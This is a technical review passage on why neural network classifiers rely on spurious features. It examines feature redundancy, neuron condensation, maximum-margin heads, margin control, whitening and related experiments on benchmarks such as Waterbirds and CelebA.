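The direct evidence for selective redundancy comes from Addepalli and colleagues, who counted 26 colour units and 4 shape units in one small network. This covers only one pair of features, and colour has an advantage besides simplicity because it fills the background of the image. Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on features that take up more space.

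The count also has no baseline from an untrained network. A probe can decode colour even from random weights, so some of the 26 colour units may have existed before training. Their origin makes no difference to the head, but units that existed before training don't support the hypothesis that training learns simple features repeatedly.

Counting only units that pass the 90% threshold can miss copies of shape. Suppose colour and shape vary independently in the images used for the count. A unit whose correlation with colour is 0.9 can also have a correlation of √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44 with shape, which accounts for 19% of its variance. If all 26 colour units were like this and had equal variance, the variance due to shape would add up to that of about five pure shape units. A unit that mixed the two features equally would have a correlation of 0.71 with each and count as neither.

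Complex features are especially easy to undercount. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Lampinen and colleagues, points out that the natural representations of a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature can have several encodings that are not equivalent in this way. For example, a network can compute the XOR of two inputs by adding a unit that detects "the first but not the second" to one that detects "the second but not the first". The sum matches XOR perfectly, but if the inputs are balanced and independent, each unit has a correlation of only 0.58 with XOR. A representation with ten such units would count as having no copies of XOR under the 90% rule.

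In the experiments by Addepalli and colleagues on MNIST-CIFAR-10, the larger dataset they used, counting units cannot show whether the digit is copied more than the photograph, because the architecture gives each of them 512 units. The original head still underused the photograph. If replication is the reason, the digit units must be more similar to one another than the photograph units are, or have a larger scale.

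The later studies discussed below measure redundancy, alignment or variance, but none counts the copies of individual features in a large or pretrained network. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* comes closest. It analysed ResNets trained on ImageNet and found that they encoded complex features less redundantly than simple ones, learned simple features earlier and relied on them more. However, the features in that study are directions that an algorithm extracted from the representation, and the researchers could not vary complexity while holding everything else constant, so the simple features may also have been more common or more useful.

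### Redundancy in wide networks

The best evidence for redundancy in general comes from Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*. They kept a random block of units in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and measured the network's accuracy without retraining. They repeated this with 500 random blocks of each size.

| Task | Network | Units in the last hidden layer | Smallest block that acts as a clone |
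|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digits | Fully connected, 5 layers | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 1,024 | about 200 |

Doimo and colleagues call a block of units a clone once it is large enough to substitute for the whole layer, meaning that it classifies almost all the training examples correctly and that a linear map from its units reproduces the full representation almost perfectly. The small errors that remain are nearly uncorrelated. As blocks grow beyond this size, the gap between their test error and that of a large ensemble of networks shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units, the same rate at which averaging independent measurements reduces error.

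These results put a rough lower limit on the number of copies. In the CIFAR-10 network, a random block of 100 units would miss a feature carried by only 4 of the 512 units 42% of the time, and one carried by 20 units about 1% of the time. The blocks stayed near 100% accuracy on the training data, so if losing an important feature reduced accuracy much, many units very likely carried each one. Wide networks therefore probably replicate complex features when they need them to fit the data.

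The experiment cannot show whether simple features have more copies than complex ones, because a random block of units contains about the same proportions of each as the whole layer. If 450 of the 512 units carried colour and 62 carried shape, a random block of 100 would contain about 88 colour units and 12 shape units. It could reproduce the whole layer just as well as a block from a network that divided its units equally between colour and shape. The datasets also lack a simple feature that makes a complex one unnecessary, which is the situation the replication account is meant to explain.

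Clones appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay and reached zero training error. The CIFAR-10 network reached zero error after about 160 epochs, and its larger blocks did so over the next 20. Without weight decay, the errors in reconstructing the layer stayed correlated. Doimo and colleagues also found no clones in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, even when they widened the last layer to 8,192 units. The widest network still misclassified about 8% of the training images, and half of its units could not reproduce the rest. The clearest evidence of redundancy therefore does not extend to ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s, which much of the research on distribution shift uses.

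*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that many random subsets of units from a layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 do about as well as the full layer on other tasks. The size of the subset needed depends on the task and the pretraining loss, and redundancy was much greater after adversarial training. This doesn't contradict the previous finding, because a subset can contain enough information for a new task without containing everything the network learned about ImageNet's thousand classes. The dependence on the task would also fit selective redundancy if tasks that rely on simple features needed fewer units, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to test this.

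### How training could produce copies

A network can learn copies of the same feature when its initial weights are very small. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly analysed this case for networks with one hidden layer in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018). If the initial weights are proportional to a small number λ, the network's scores are proportional to λ², so they start almost at zero. The gradient of each example's loss with respect to the scores then stays nearly constant until some weights have grown.

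During this phase, the hidden units barely affect one another. As in the first steps of Shah and colleagues' proof, each unit's input weights move in the direction of the average of y·x over the examples that activate it, or in the opposite direction if its output weight is negative. A ReLU unit can divide a finite training set into active and inactive examples in only finitely many ways, so the weights can settle on only finitely many directions. If there are many more units than directions, many units end up with nearly the same direction.

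Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) survey later work on this effect in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*. They say a layer condenses when its units form groups with similar outputs. Few groups exist at first, but more appear as training continues, which lets the network fit more complicated functions. Two ReLU units whose weights point in the same direction are exact copies up to scale. This is a much stricter standard of copying than a shared correlation of 90% with colour.

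At the start of training, more units should move towards simple directions than towards complex ones. The argument is easiest for tanh, which is almost linear near zero, so every example contributes to the average of y·x whatever the unit's weights are. A linear feature contributes consistently to this average, while the inputs to an XOR feature contribute nothing. All the units therefore move towards the same line, in one direction or its opposite, and the linear feature determines that line. Experiments with tanh networks show such a pair of opposite directions early in training.

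This argument covers only the beginning of training. The survey does not relate the size of later groups to the complexity of the features they carry. Units could later switch from the first groups to complex features until simple and complex features had equal numbers of units, or most could stay in the first groups. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the share of units that detected XOR grew with the share of exceptions to the spurious feature, so how units are divided among features also depends on the data.

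It is also unclear how strongly ordinary networks condense. Theory describes two regimes for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In one, the hidden weights barely move during training, and in the other they change greatly and condense. A network lies on the boundary between these regimes if the weights of both layers start with a standard deviation of 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. Common software defaults use a similar scale. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can produce condensation without small initial weights.

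Xu and colleagues also found condensation in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, though much less in the first. This is compatible with the absence of clones in ResNet-50, since some units can closely resemble each other while others carry information that no others do. Selective redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would chance differences in how many units represent each feature.

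Copies can also form late. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) followed 200 hidden units in a small ReLU network trained with weight decay. The network fitted the data within a few hundred epochs, and the sizes of its weights levelled off around epoch 16,000. The units within each group kept converging in direction long after that. This agrees with Doimo and colleagues' finding that clones need weight decay and training to zero error. But copying that happens late gives less reason to expect a bias towards simple features, because by then the network has had time to learn the complex ones too.

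### Variance when the network learns both features

For a maximum-margin head, the variance a feature explains is more informative than the number of units that encode it, because variance reflects both the number of copies and their scale. Lampinen and colleagues found that an easy feature explains more variance than a hard one even when the network has learned both perfectly.

The network had a separate output for each feature, so it needed to learn both. But when the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variance in the last hidden layer, the network classified the easy feature perfectly and the hard feature no better than chance. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions.

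Deeper networks and networks with smaller initial weights had larger gaps between the features, as expected from early condensation onto simple directions. Layer width made little difference.

Most of the gap seems to arise because networks learn the easy feature first and because the hard feature can take several forms inside the network. To allow for these forms, Lampinen and colleagues also measured the variance explained by every combination of the hard feature's inputs. The gap remained large when the network learned both features together. It disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

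Some individual units carry information about both the easy and the hard feature. The units that eventually carried the most information about the hard feature had also carried the most about the easy feature early in training, and most of them continued to vary more with the easy feature. Only some of the units that first responded to the easy feature later responded to the hard one as well. Assigning each unit to a single feature would miss this overlap.

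Another of their measurements is closer to a count of copies. They rescaled every unit to a variance of 1, fitted a classifier to decode each feature, and checked how evenly its weights were spread over the units. The weights for harder features were concentrated on fewer units, even when the network had learned the hard feature first. This is evidence that simple features are spread over more units, since rescaling removes differences in the units' overall scale. However, because units respond to more than one feature, rescaling does not remove differences in how strongly each feature affects a given unit.

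The imbalance also affects new classifiers. Lampinen and colleagues froze these backbones and trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on a new label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both features equally when the features were weak predictors, but relied much more on the easy feature when both were strong predictors. Gradient starvation in the backbone cannot explain this, because the backbone was frozen while the classifiers were trained on the new label. The result is good evidence for the link between representation and head, though the experiment did not vary the number of copies separately from variance.

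The bias towards simple features has exceptions. Rare features took up less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, so a feature may take up more variance because it is common rather than because it is simple. With moderate dropout, the hard feature eventually took up slightly more variance than the easy one under Adam and several other optimisers, although the easy one took up more for most of training. Since dropout also encourages condensation, condensation may not always favour simple features. For image networks, the most important exception is the ResNet that represented shape more strongly than colour in images of single objects.

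### Spurious cues in the length of the representation

A spurious feature can also affect a classifier through the length of the whole representation, without extra copies or larger values in particular units. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) describe such a case in *SpurAudio*, a benchmark of 16,378 sound clips. Each clip combines a target sound, such as a cough, with a background 8 decibels quieter. The classifier gets one or five labelled clips per class and must label others. In the shifted test, the backgrounds no longer match the classes as they did in the labelled clips.

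Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that a change of background mostly shortened the vector of units and left its direction largely intact. A head based on cosine similarity, which compares only directions, should then resist the shift better than an ordinary linear head. The results with five labelled clips per class support this for only one of the six backbones (accuracy lost under the shift, in percentage points, with shifted accuracy in brackets):

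| Backbone | Ordinary head | Cosine head | Proto-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64, a small network | 12.65 (63.1%) | 5.97 (59.2%) | 2.01 (54.6%) |
| ResNet-12 | 10.84 (68.6%) | 11.21 (65.0%) | 3.15 (57.7%) |
| CLAP | 8.47 (87.0%) | 8.71 (86.6%) | 1.75 (95.7%) |
| AudioMAE | 12.15 (81.0%) | 12.24 (82.1%) | 2.40 (95.1%) |
| AST | 7.64 (88.2%) | 9.14 (87.3%) | 2.56 (95.1%) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 9.35 (84.5%) | 10.39 (84.5%) | 1.49 (96.7%) |

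Even on Conv64, the cosine head was less accurate under the shift than the ordinary head. Its accuracy fell less because it started lower. For ResNet-12, Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute the failure to background information that affects the vector's direction as well as its length. This probably also explains why the cosine head did not reduce the drop in accuracy on the four large pretrained backbones. Proto-LP did much better on those, but it labels all the test clips jointly and uses the similarities among them, so ignoring length cannot explain its whole advantage.

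Cosine similarity would not undo replication, because it divides every unit by the same number and so leaves 26 colour units and 4 shape units in the same proportion. *SpurAudio* is relevant because a count of copies, or even the variance of each unit, can miss part of how a representation carries a spurious cue. It does not show that the backgrounds are simpler than the sounds to be recognised.

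### Counting copies before and after changing them

A decisive test would use a large network and a semi-synthetic dataset in which the simple and complex features can vary independently. For each feature, researchers would count the units that carry it, at several correlation thresholds, and measure the variance it explains. They would repeat this on the untrained or pretrained backbone to find out what training added. If redundancy is selective, the simple feature should still have more copies after every unit is rescaled to the same variance.

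The next step is to change the number of copies without changing the information in the representation, for example by merging them. *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation* (2024) shows that convolutional units with the same direction can be combined without altering the network's output. But copies are rarely exact in practice, and Xu and colleagues warn that merging units in a network that has not fully condensed can reduce its accuracy.

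Adding exact duplicates avoids this problem. In the Coloured MNIST network, adding five duplicates of each shape unit would increase the number of shape units from 4 to 24. In the two-feature example, the maximum-margin head's total weight on colour would then fall from 1.73 to 1.04, and its total weight on shape would rise from 0.27 to 0.96. The researchers would have to refit the head on the original data, because balanced data would favour shape even without the duplicates. They would also have to choose units that encode little colour information, since duplicating a unit that encodes both features strengthens both.

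Multiplying the original shape units by √6 instead of duplicating them would separate the effect of the number of units from the effect of their scale. A maximum-margin head should respond in the same way to either change, while a head with a penalty on absolute weights should respond only to the rescaling. Both changes would be easy to make on MNIST-CIFAR-10, where the digit and photograph units are already separate. If the refitted head used the photographs more, this would show that copies affect its preference. Counts would still be needed to show that large networks make more copies of simple features.

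## Whether the preference for large margins is the cause

According to the replication account, the backbone copies simple features and the head is biased toward large margins, which amounts to a bias toward small weights. If the margin bias alone can explain why a head relies on a spurious feature, then that reliance is not evidence of copying. Several theoretical papers derive the reliance from the margin bias without assuming any copying.

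### Skews in the training data

Nagarajan and colleagues begin with a dataset on which the maximum-margin head succeeds. The core feature always equals the label, +1 or −1. The spurious feature equals the label in most examples, say 90%, and has the opposite sign in the rest. A head with weights w_c and w_s must satisfy w_c + w_s ≥ 1 on the majority and w_c − w_s ≥ 1 on the exceptions. Adding the two conditions gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The head therefore ignores the spurious feature, however rare the exceptions are. Even 26 copies of the spurious feature would not change this, because any weight on them would only increase the norm.

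In real images the core feature varies in strength. Suppose shape is the core feature and background is the spurious one. Among animals on their usual background, the lowest shape value is 0.2. Among the few animals on the other background, the lowest is 1. This difference can arise even if shapes are equally clear on average in both groups, because a small group contains fewer unusual animals. A head that uses only shape needs a weight of 5, with a squared norm of 25. If it also uses the background, the conditions become 0.2w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − w_s ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_c = 1.67 and w_s = 0.67, with a squared norm of 3.2. This head classifies all the training examples correctly but misclassifies any new animal on the other background whose shape value is below 0.4.

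Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. They measure it by r, the weight norm that a core-only head needs for the exceptions divided by the norm it needs for all the data. Here r is 1/5. For a spurious feature of ±1, and under conditions that keep the task easy, they prove that the weight on the spurious feature, w_s, is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, w_s is at least 0.8. On images of digits and on CIFAR-10, they found that the required norm grows with the number of training examples, so rarer exceptions mean a smaller r. They do not explain this growth.

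Copies of the background would make no difference in this example either, because the hardest majority example and the hardest exception already determine both total weights. Copies can affect a maximum-margin head only if the training data don't fully determine these weights, either because there are no exceptions or because the head can fit the exceptions another way.

A second kind of skew, called statistical skew, comes from stopping training early. In the first dataset, the first gradient step moves the spurious weight 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as far as the core weight, and later steps correct this only slowly. With an exponential loss and very small steps, the spurious weight settles at ½ log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.1, while the core weight keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of training time. The ratio of spurious to core weight is about 0.17 after 1,000 units of time and still 0.08 after a million.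 Copying the spurious unit would make the total spurious weight settle sooner, but at the same value.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of every training image, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it did not. They repeated the first kind until it was ten times as common. Repeating examples does not change the maximum-margin solution, but both a fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 relied more on the spurious feature. The preference for large margins therefore cannot be the whole explanation, even when there is a simple linear boundary on the core feature.

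### The cost of memorising exceptions

A large network can fit exceptions one at a time, as the Waterbirds networks did. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains why a preference for small weights can favour fitting exceptions this way over learning the core feature. It uses a linear model with one core input, one spurious input and many noise inputs. With enough noise inputs, the noise in different examples is almost orthogonal, so the model can correct its score for one example while barely affecting the others. Each correction adds roughly the same amount to the squared norm of the weights.

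The maximum-margin solution favours the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorise. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and the spurious feature is wrong in 50 of them. The core feature is noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 around the label, so it falls on the wrong side of zero in about 160 examples. A model has to memorise 50 examples if it relies on the spurious feature and at least 160 if it relies on the core feature. The maximum-margin solution therefore favours the spurious feature, even though neither feature has copies.

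Sagawa and colleagues prove that in this setting the worst-group error of the maximum-margin classifier can be at least two thirds. The theorem applies only when exceptions make up at most about one example in 2,000, but their simulations show the effect at 10%. In those simulations, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equally common, the largest models did best.

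Their experiment on Waterbirds comes close to testing the head alone. They passed the representation of a frozen ResNet-18 through a layer of random ReLU units and fitted a linear head to the output, giving more weight to the smaller groups. With 90 random units, worst-group error was 26.6%. With enough units to fit the training data perfectly, it was 42.4% at best, even though average accuracy improved. Adding units made the exceptions easier to memorise without removing any information about the birds.

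Weighting the smaller groups more heavily could not prevent this, because example weights in the loss do not change the maximum-margin solution. Discarding majority examples did help, because it left fewer examples for a model relying on the core feature to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network, trained on all the data with weighting. This is another reason balanced data matter so much when refitting a head.

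The argument assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) remove this condition in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their example, one input always equals the label. A second input is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 inputs are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, so it had fewer weights than examples, and it could have reached zero error using only the weight on the first input.

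The model classified all the training examples correctly. But even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was below 40% on a test set where the spurious input matched the label in only 10% of examples. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the spurious input matched the label and about 30% of the rest.

The weight norm again explains this. The spurious input is ten times as large as the core input, so the model needs only a tenth of the weight on it to reach a given score. The model still has to fit the exceptions, and it does so using their noise. If there is a single exception, setting the noise weights to γ times that example's noise (with the sign of its label) adds about 298γ to its margin. The other margins change by only about √298 · γ ≈ 17γ, in either direction.

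Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the spurious input than on the core one if fewer than 10% of the examples are exceptions, the number of inputs d is large relative to the number of exceptions k, and the scale of the spurious input is more than a constant times √(d/k).

The last condition connects this result with replication. To a maximum-margin head, a unit with ten times the scale is equivalent to 100 exact copies, so the theorem also applies to a spurious feature whose number of copies exceeds a constant times d/k. The two accounts are compatible, because Puli and colleagues show what a head does when the spurious feature has a large scale, and replication is one way for a backbone to produce that scale. Their result also adds a missing explanation to the view that only the head is at fault, namely why a head might prefer the spurious feature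 even when the training data contain exceptions and the core feature is perfectly reliable.

### Making the margins equal

In the same setup, a classifier that uses only the core input gives every training example the same margin, while one that relies on the spurious input gives the majority a larger margin than the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are fewer inputs than examples, the only linear classifier with equal positive margins is the one that uses the core input alone.

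They use this to design loss functions they call margin control. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the score on the correct side rises, whereas these losses fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise. One version multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, and applies the usual loss to the product. Spectral decoupling, the remedy for gradient starvation, penalizes squared scores, which has a similar effect.

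Puli and colleagues report that, on image and language benchmarks, margin control did at least as well as two-stage methods that require more computation, and it needed no labels for the spurious feature during training. When those labels were also unavailable for validation, it outperformed both standard training and the two-stage methods. These experiments support margin control as a remedy, but they don't show that the head caused the problem, because the new losses also change how the backbone trains.

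Equal margins also can't identify the core feature unless some training examples break the spurious correlation. If colour and shape are both noiseless and agree on every training image, a head that uses only colour gives equal margins too, so margin control gives no reason to prefer shape.

### Whitening the representation

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) changes the representation that the head receives and keeps the loss the same. Whitening gives the representation zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between units. Rosenfeld and colleagues' DARE applies whitening within each training domain.

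The effect follows from rewriting the norm that a maximum-margin head minimises. Let u₁, u₂, … be the principal directions of the representation, which are perpendicular to each other and uncorrelated over the training data, and let λ_k be the variance along u_k. For a centred representation x, define the rescaled coordinate z_k = (u_k · x)/√λ_k, which has variance 1, and the corresponding weight v_k = √λ_k (u_k · w). Then

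w · x = Σ v_k z_k and ‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k.

In the first equation, v_k measures how much direction k contributes to the scores. The second gives the squared weight norm needed for that contribution. If one direction has 25 times the variance of another, it needs 1/25 of the squared norm to make the same contribution. A maximum-margin head therefore favors directions of large variance, which Holstege and colleagues treat as the simple ones.

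Copying a feature produces such directions. Suppose colour and shape are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and a representation holds 26 exact copies of colour and 4 of shape. Its variance is 26 along one direction for colour, 4 along another for shape, and 0 along any direction orthogonal to both. Whitening sets both nonzero variances to 1, and a maximum-margin head then minimises Σ v_k² instead.

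Whitening also removes the effect of exact copies when colour and shape are correlated, as they are in biased training data. On whitened data, the head minimises the variance of its scores. The scores depend only on the total weight a on colour and the total weight b on shape, so the number of copies has no effect. In the two-feature example of Addepalli and colleagues, the variance is (a + b)² + (a² + b²)/12, and the margin condition is a + b ≥ 2. The minimum is at a = b = 1, compared with a = 1.73 and b = 0.27 for the original head. As before, equal weights leave a reversed example tied on average.

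Minimising the variance of the scores also links whitening to margin control. For centred data with labels of +1 and −1, this is equivalent to minimising the sum of the squared margins while keeping each margin at least 1. The head therefore sets every margin to 1 if possible.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on simulated data with a core feature, a spurious feature with five times the scale, and a varying number of noise inputs. The spurious feature matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples and 50% of the test examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy, even in the worst group, when there were fewer noise inputs than training examples, and it still did much better than standard training when there were more.

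They also derive the weights of the whitened head as the number of examples and the larger number of noise inputs grow in proportion. Let σ² be the noise variance of the core feature and, before scaling, of the spurious feature. Let ρ be the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, which is 0.8 when they match 90% of the time. The contributions of the two features to the score, per unit of label or attribute, tend to

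core: (1 + σ² − ρ²)/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)
spurious: ρσ²/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²).

The scale of the spurious feature does not appear in either formula. The noise does, and it determines how much whitening can achieve:

| Noise variance σ² | Contribution of the core feature | Contribution of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (the simulation) | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

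The whitened head barely uses the spurious feature when the features are nearly noiseless. It does use the spurious feature when they are noisy, because that feature then adds information that the core feature lacks.

### What whitening achieves on benchmarks

Holstege and colleagues fitted heads to ResNet-50 representations of Waterbirds and CelebA and to BERT representations of MultiNLI. They used the original, imbalanced training data and chose the weight penalty without group labels. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. The improvement was also significant on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. The effect on MultiNLI may be weak because negation words are not a simple feature in this sense, or because a classifier needs them to judge whether one sentence contradicts another.

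Standardisation gives every unit a variance of 1 but, unlike whitening, leaves the correlations between units, so 26 copies of colour would still outweigh 4 of shape. On Waterbirds, whitening beat standardisation by 23.6 points, which puts standardisation about 10 points below no preprocessing. Equalising the units' scales therefore did not help, but also removing their correlations did. This would be expected if the head's preference for the background came from many correlated units rather than a few large ones.

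The evidence is indirect, because standardisation also enlarges units that carry mostly noise, and because correlated units need not be copies of one feature. The pattern also depends on the backbone, since standardisation and whitening did about equally well with a vision transformer on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues also found that standardisation reduced the heads' reliance on directions of large variance, though less than whitening did. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds still fell, so reducing this kind of simplicity bias does not always make a head more robust.

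Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, even though DFR already balances the groups. However, Holstege and colleagues used much less data for DFR than the original version did. Their validation set had the same background bias as the training set and only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample contained at most 52 images for 2,048 units. They also replaced the penalty on absolute weights with one on squared weights, which makes the head sensitive to copies. Whitening did not significantly improve DFR on CelebA or MultiNLI.

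Whitening can fail when there are too few examples to estimate the variances. If the number of noise inputs is close to the number of examples, some directions have almost no variance in the training data. Whitening magnifies them until they have as much influence as any other direction, and the head can then use them to fit individual examples. In the theorem, the squared norm of the noise weights contains the factor ψ/(ψ − 1), where ψ is the number of noise inputs per example. This factor is 2 when ψ = 2 but 101 when ψ = 1.01. In the simulation, accuracy was poor when there were as many noise inputs as examples.

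To avoid this, Holstege and colleagues use an estimator that adjusts the variances before whitening. On the three benchmarks, it did not differ significantly from ordinary whitening. The problem could still matter for replication, because real copies are inexact. The small differences between near-copies have low variance, and whitening enlarges them along with any useful feature that has few copies.

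### When the preference survives margin control

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins are not the only cause of reliance on spurious features, because a network can still favour the spurious feature when its margins are kept small. They use "feature" to mean an eigenfunction of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. The eigenfunctions are independent patterns over the inputs that together make up the kernel, and each has an eigenvalue that determines how fast the network learns it.

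For a linear network, each eigenfunction is the projection of the input onto a fixed direction. Its eigenvalue is the mean squared value of the data along that direction, which is the variance when the data are centred. The eigenfunction definition therefore largely agrees with that of Holstege and colleagues here, but neither refers to a property such as colour, and one eigenfunction can mix several such properties.

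Lim and colleagues model the training data as clusters of points. The larger clusters contain examples that follow the spurious correlation, and the smaller ones contain the exceptions. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, a linear network trained with squared loss gives the direction of a cluster a weight of size

π/(s² + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and s² is the average variance within clusters. With s² = 0.5, a cluster that holds 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one that holds 5% gets 0.09. With s² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and with no variance at all they are equal. The preference for the majority thus depends on how far the examples spread around the cluster centres.

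The preference appears under squared loss, which does not push scores towards infinity, so it is not an effect of maximising margins. Lim and colleagues also prove that spectral decoupling leads to the same relative weights in the limit of an infinitely strong penalty on squared scores, so the preference remains even under the strictest control of margins.

The two papers describe nearly the same solution, although this result seems to contradict the results on whitening. Holstege and colleagues show that, for centred data, a linear model with the basic form of spectral decoupling is equivalent to a head on whitened data with a penalty on squared weights. When the penalty is very strong, that head has the same direction as one trained with squared loss. Their own theorem also leads to the squared-loss solution, because with more noise inputs than examples the whitened maximum-margin head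 is exactly a least-squares fit to the labels.

The difference lies in the data. Holstege and colleagues set the noise variance in their simulation to 0.01, where the least-squares solution relies almost entirely on the core feature. Lim and colleagues emphasise data with a large spread within clusters, where the best linear predictor also uses features typical of the majority. The noisier rows of the table above show the same behaviour. Whitening removes the advantage of large-variance directions, but a spurious feature still helps prediction on noisy training data.

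Lim and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks. A two-layer ReLU network reached about 92% accuracy on their version of Coloured MNIST, whether trained with cross-entropy, squared loss or spectral decoupling. The same network reached more than 98% on digits without the colour bias. Controlling the margin did not restore the lost accuracy in this experiment.

Lim and colleagues' evidence from a pretrained ResNet-18 is weaker. They compared its test predictions with the true labels and with "shortcut labels", which count an image as a waterbird only if it shows a waterbird on water. Under all three losses on Waterbirds, the predictions matched the shortcut labels about 83% of the time and the true labels about 82%. On CelebA the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. These differences are small, and Lim and colleagues had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at what the network predicted for most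 images in each group. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether spectral decoupling helped the worst group. Pezeshki and colleagues had found a large gain in worst-group accuracy on CelebA with a tuned variant.

In another of their tests, pretraining mattered more than the loss. The task was to tell cats from dogs, with fur colour as the spurious cue. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch depended mainly on fur colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains both animals, depended mainly on the true label. They trained both with cross-entropy, so a preference for large margins cannot account for the difference. The pretrained backbone gave the head a different representation.

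### Beyond the maximum-margin theorem

Few real classifiers meet all the conditions of Soudry and colleagues' theorem, but some of the preference for spurious features survives without them.

Neither early stopping nor a penalty on squared weights, such as weight decay, removes the preference for directions of large variance. Gradient descent learns those directions first, so stopping early still favours them. Holstege and colleagues show that a penalty of strength τ adds τ Σ v_k²/λ_k to the loss, so a contribution v_k along a direction of variance λ_k is penalised more when λ_k is small. Puli and colleagues found that their linear model kept relying on the spurious input under such a penalty. A strong penalty can still improve robustness by making exceptions harder to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues trained large models with extra weight on the smaller groups and found that stronger penalties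 lowered worst-group error but raised average error.

When no head can separate the training data, the weights converge to finite values that depend on every example. Weighting the smaller groups more heavily then works again. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in one such case the worst-group error is below one quarter, while the maximum-margin classifier's is at least two thirds. Ordinary training can still favour the spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression, which has no margin to maximise. They prove a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, which means that using the feature can improve predictions as long as the test data resemble the training data.

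Joint training of the head and the backbone is a more serious problem for the replication account. Holstege and colleagues cite *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2020) as one of the papers that extend the maximum-margin description to some deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant. For such networks, the relevant margin is measured relative to the size of all the weights, including the backbone's.

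On that measure, copies can lose their advantage. Suppose each copy of a feature needs one backbone weight u and one head weight w, and the feature must have a total influence of v on the score. With n copies, each product uw must equal v/n. The minimum of u² + w² for each copy is then 2v/n, so the total is 2v for any number of copies. If the backbone is fixed and only the head's weights count, the sum of squared weights is v²/n, which falls with every added copy. Maximizing the margin therefore favours copied features when a head is fitted to a finished backbone, but not, in this simple model, when both layers train together. In that case, copies would have to affect the outcome by speeding up learning, as they do when only the head trains.

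## Reconstructing features from the outputs and its semi-synthetic tests

If a linear head underuses shape because colour has more copies, a head that is unaffected by the number of copies should use shape more. To train such a head, Addepalli and colleagues designed the Feature Reconstruction Regularizer (FRR), a penalty that is small when the class scores contain enough information to rebuild the representation. If the scores depend only on colour, they contain little information about how shape varies among swans or among bears, so the shape units are hard to rebuild. Making the scores depend on shape too can lower the penalty.

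### The penalty and its two training stages

The penalty is the average over the training examples of

‖f(x) − T(W^T f(x))‖,

where f(x) is the representation, W^T f(x) are the class scores, and T is a linear map that tries to undo the head. T has its own weights, and training adjusts them to make the reconstruction as good as possible. The total loss is cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty.

There are far fewer scores than units, so the reconstruction is rarely exact. On MNIST-CIFAR-10, T has to rebuild 1,024 units from ten scores. Exact copies do not make this harder, because if T can rebuild one colour unit from the scores, it can rebuild the other 25 equally well.

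Whether copies of a feature increase the penalty depends on the norm. On MNIST-CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues used the max norm, the largest error in any single unit. Under this norm, 26 copies with the same error add no more to the penalty than one copy does. A norm that adds up the errors would include that error 26 times. In the two-feature example with 26 copies of colour and 4 of shape, the squared error summed over all units is smallest when colour has 6.9 times the total weight of shape. The maximum-margin head's ratio is 6.5, so such a penalty would slightly worsen the imbalance. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute errors, also includes every copy, yet Addepalli and colleagues included it among the options they tried on DomainBed.

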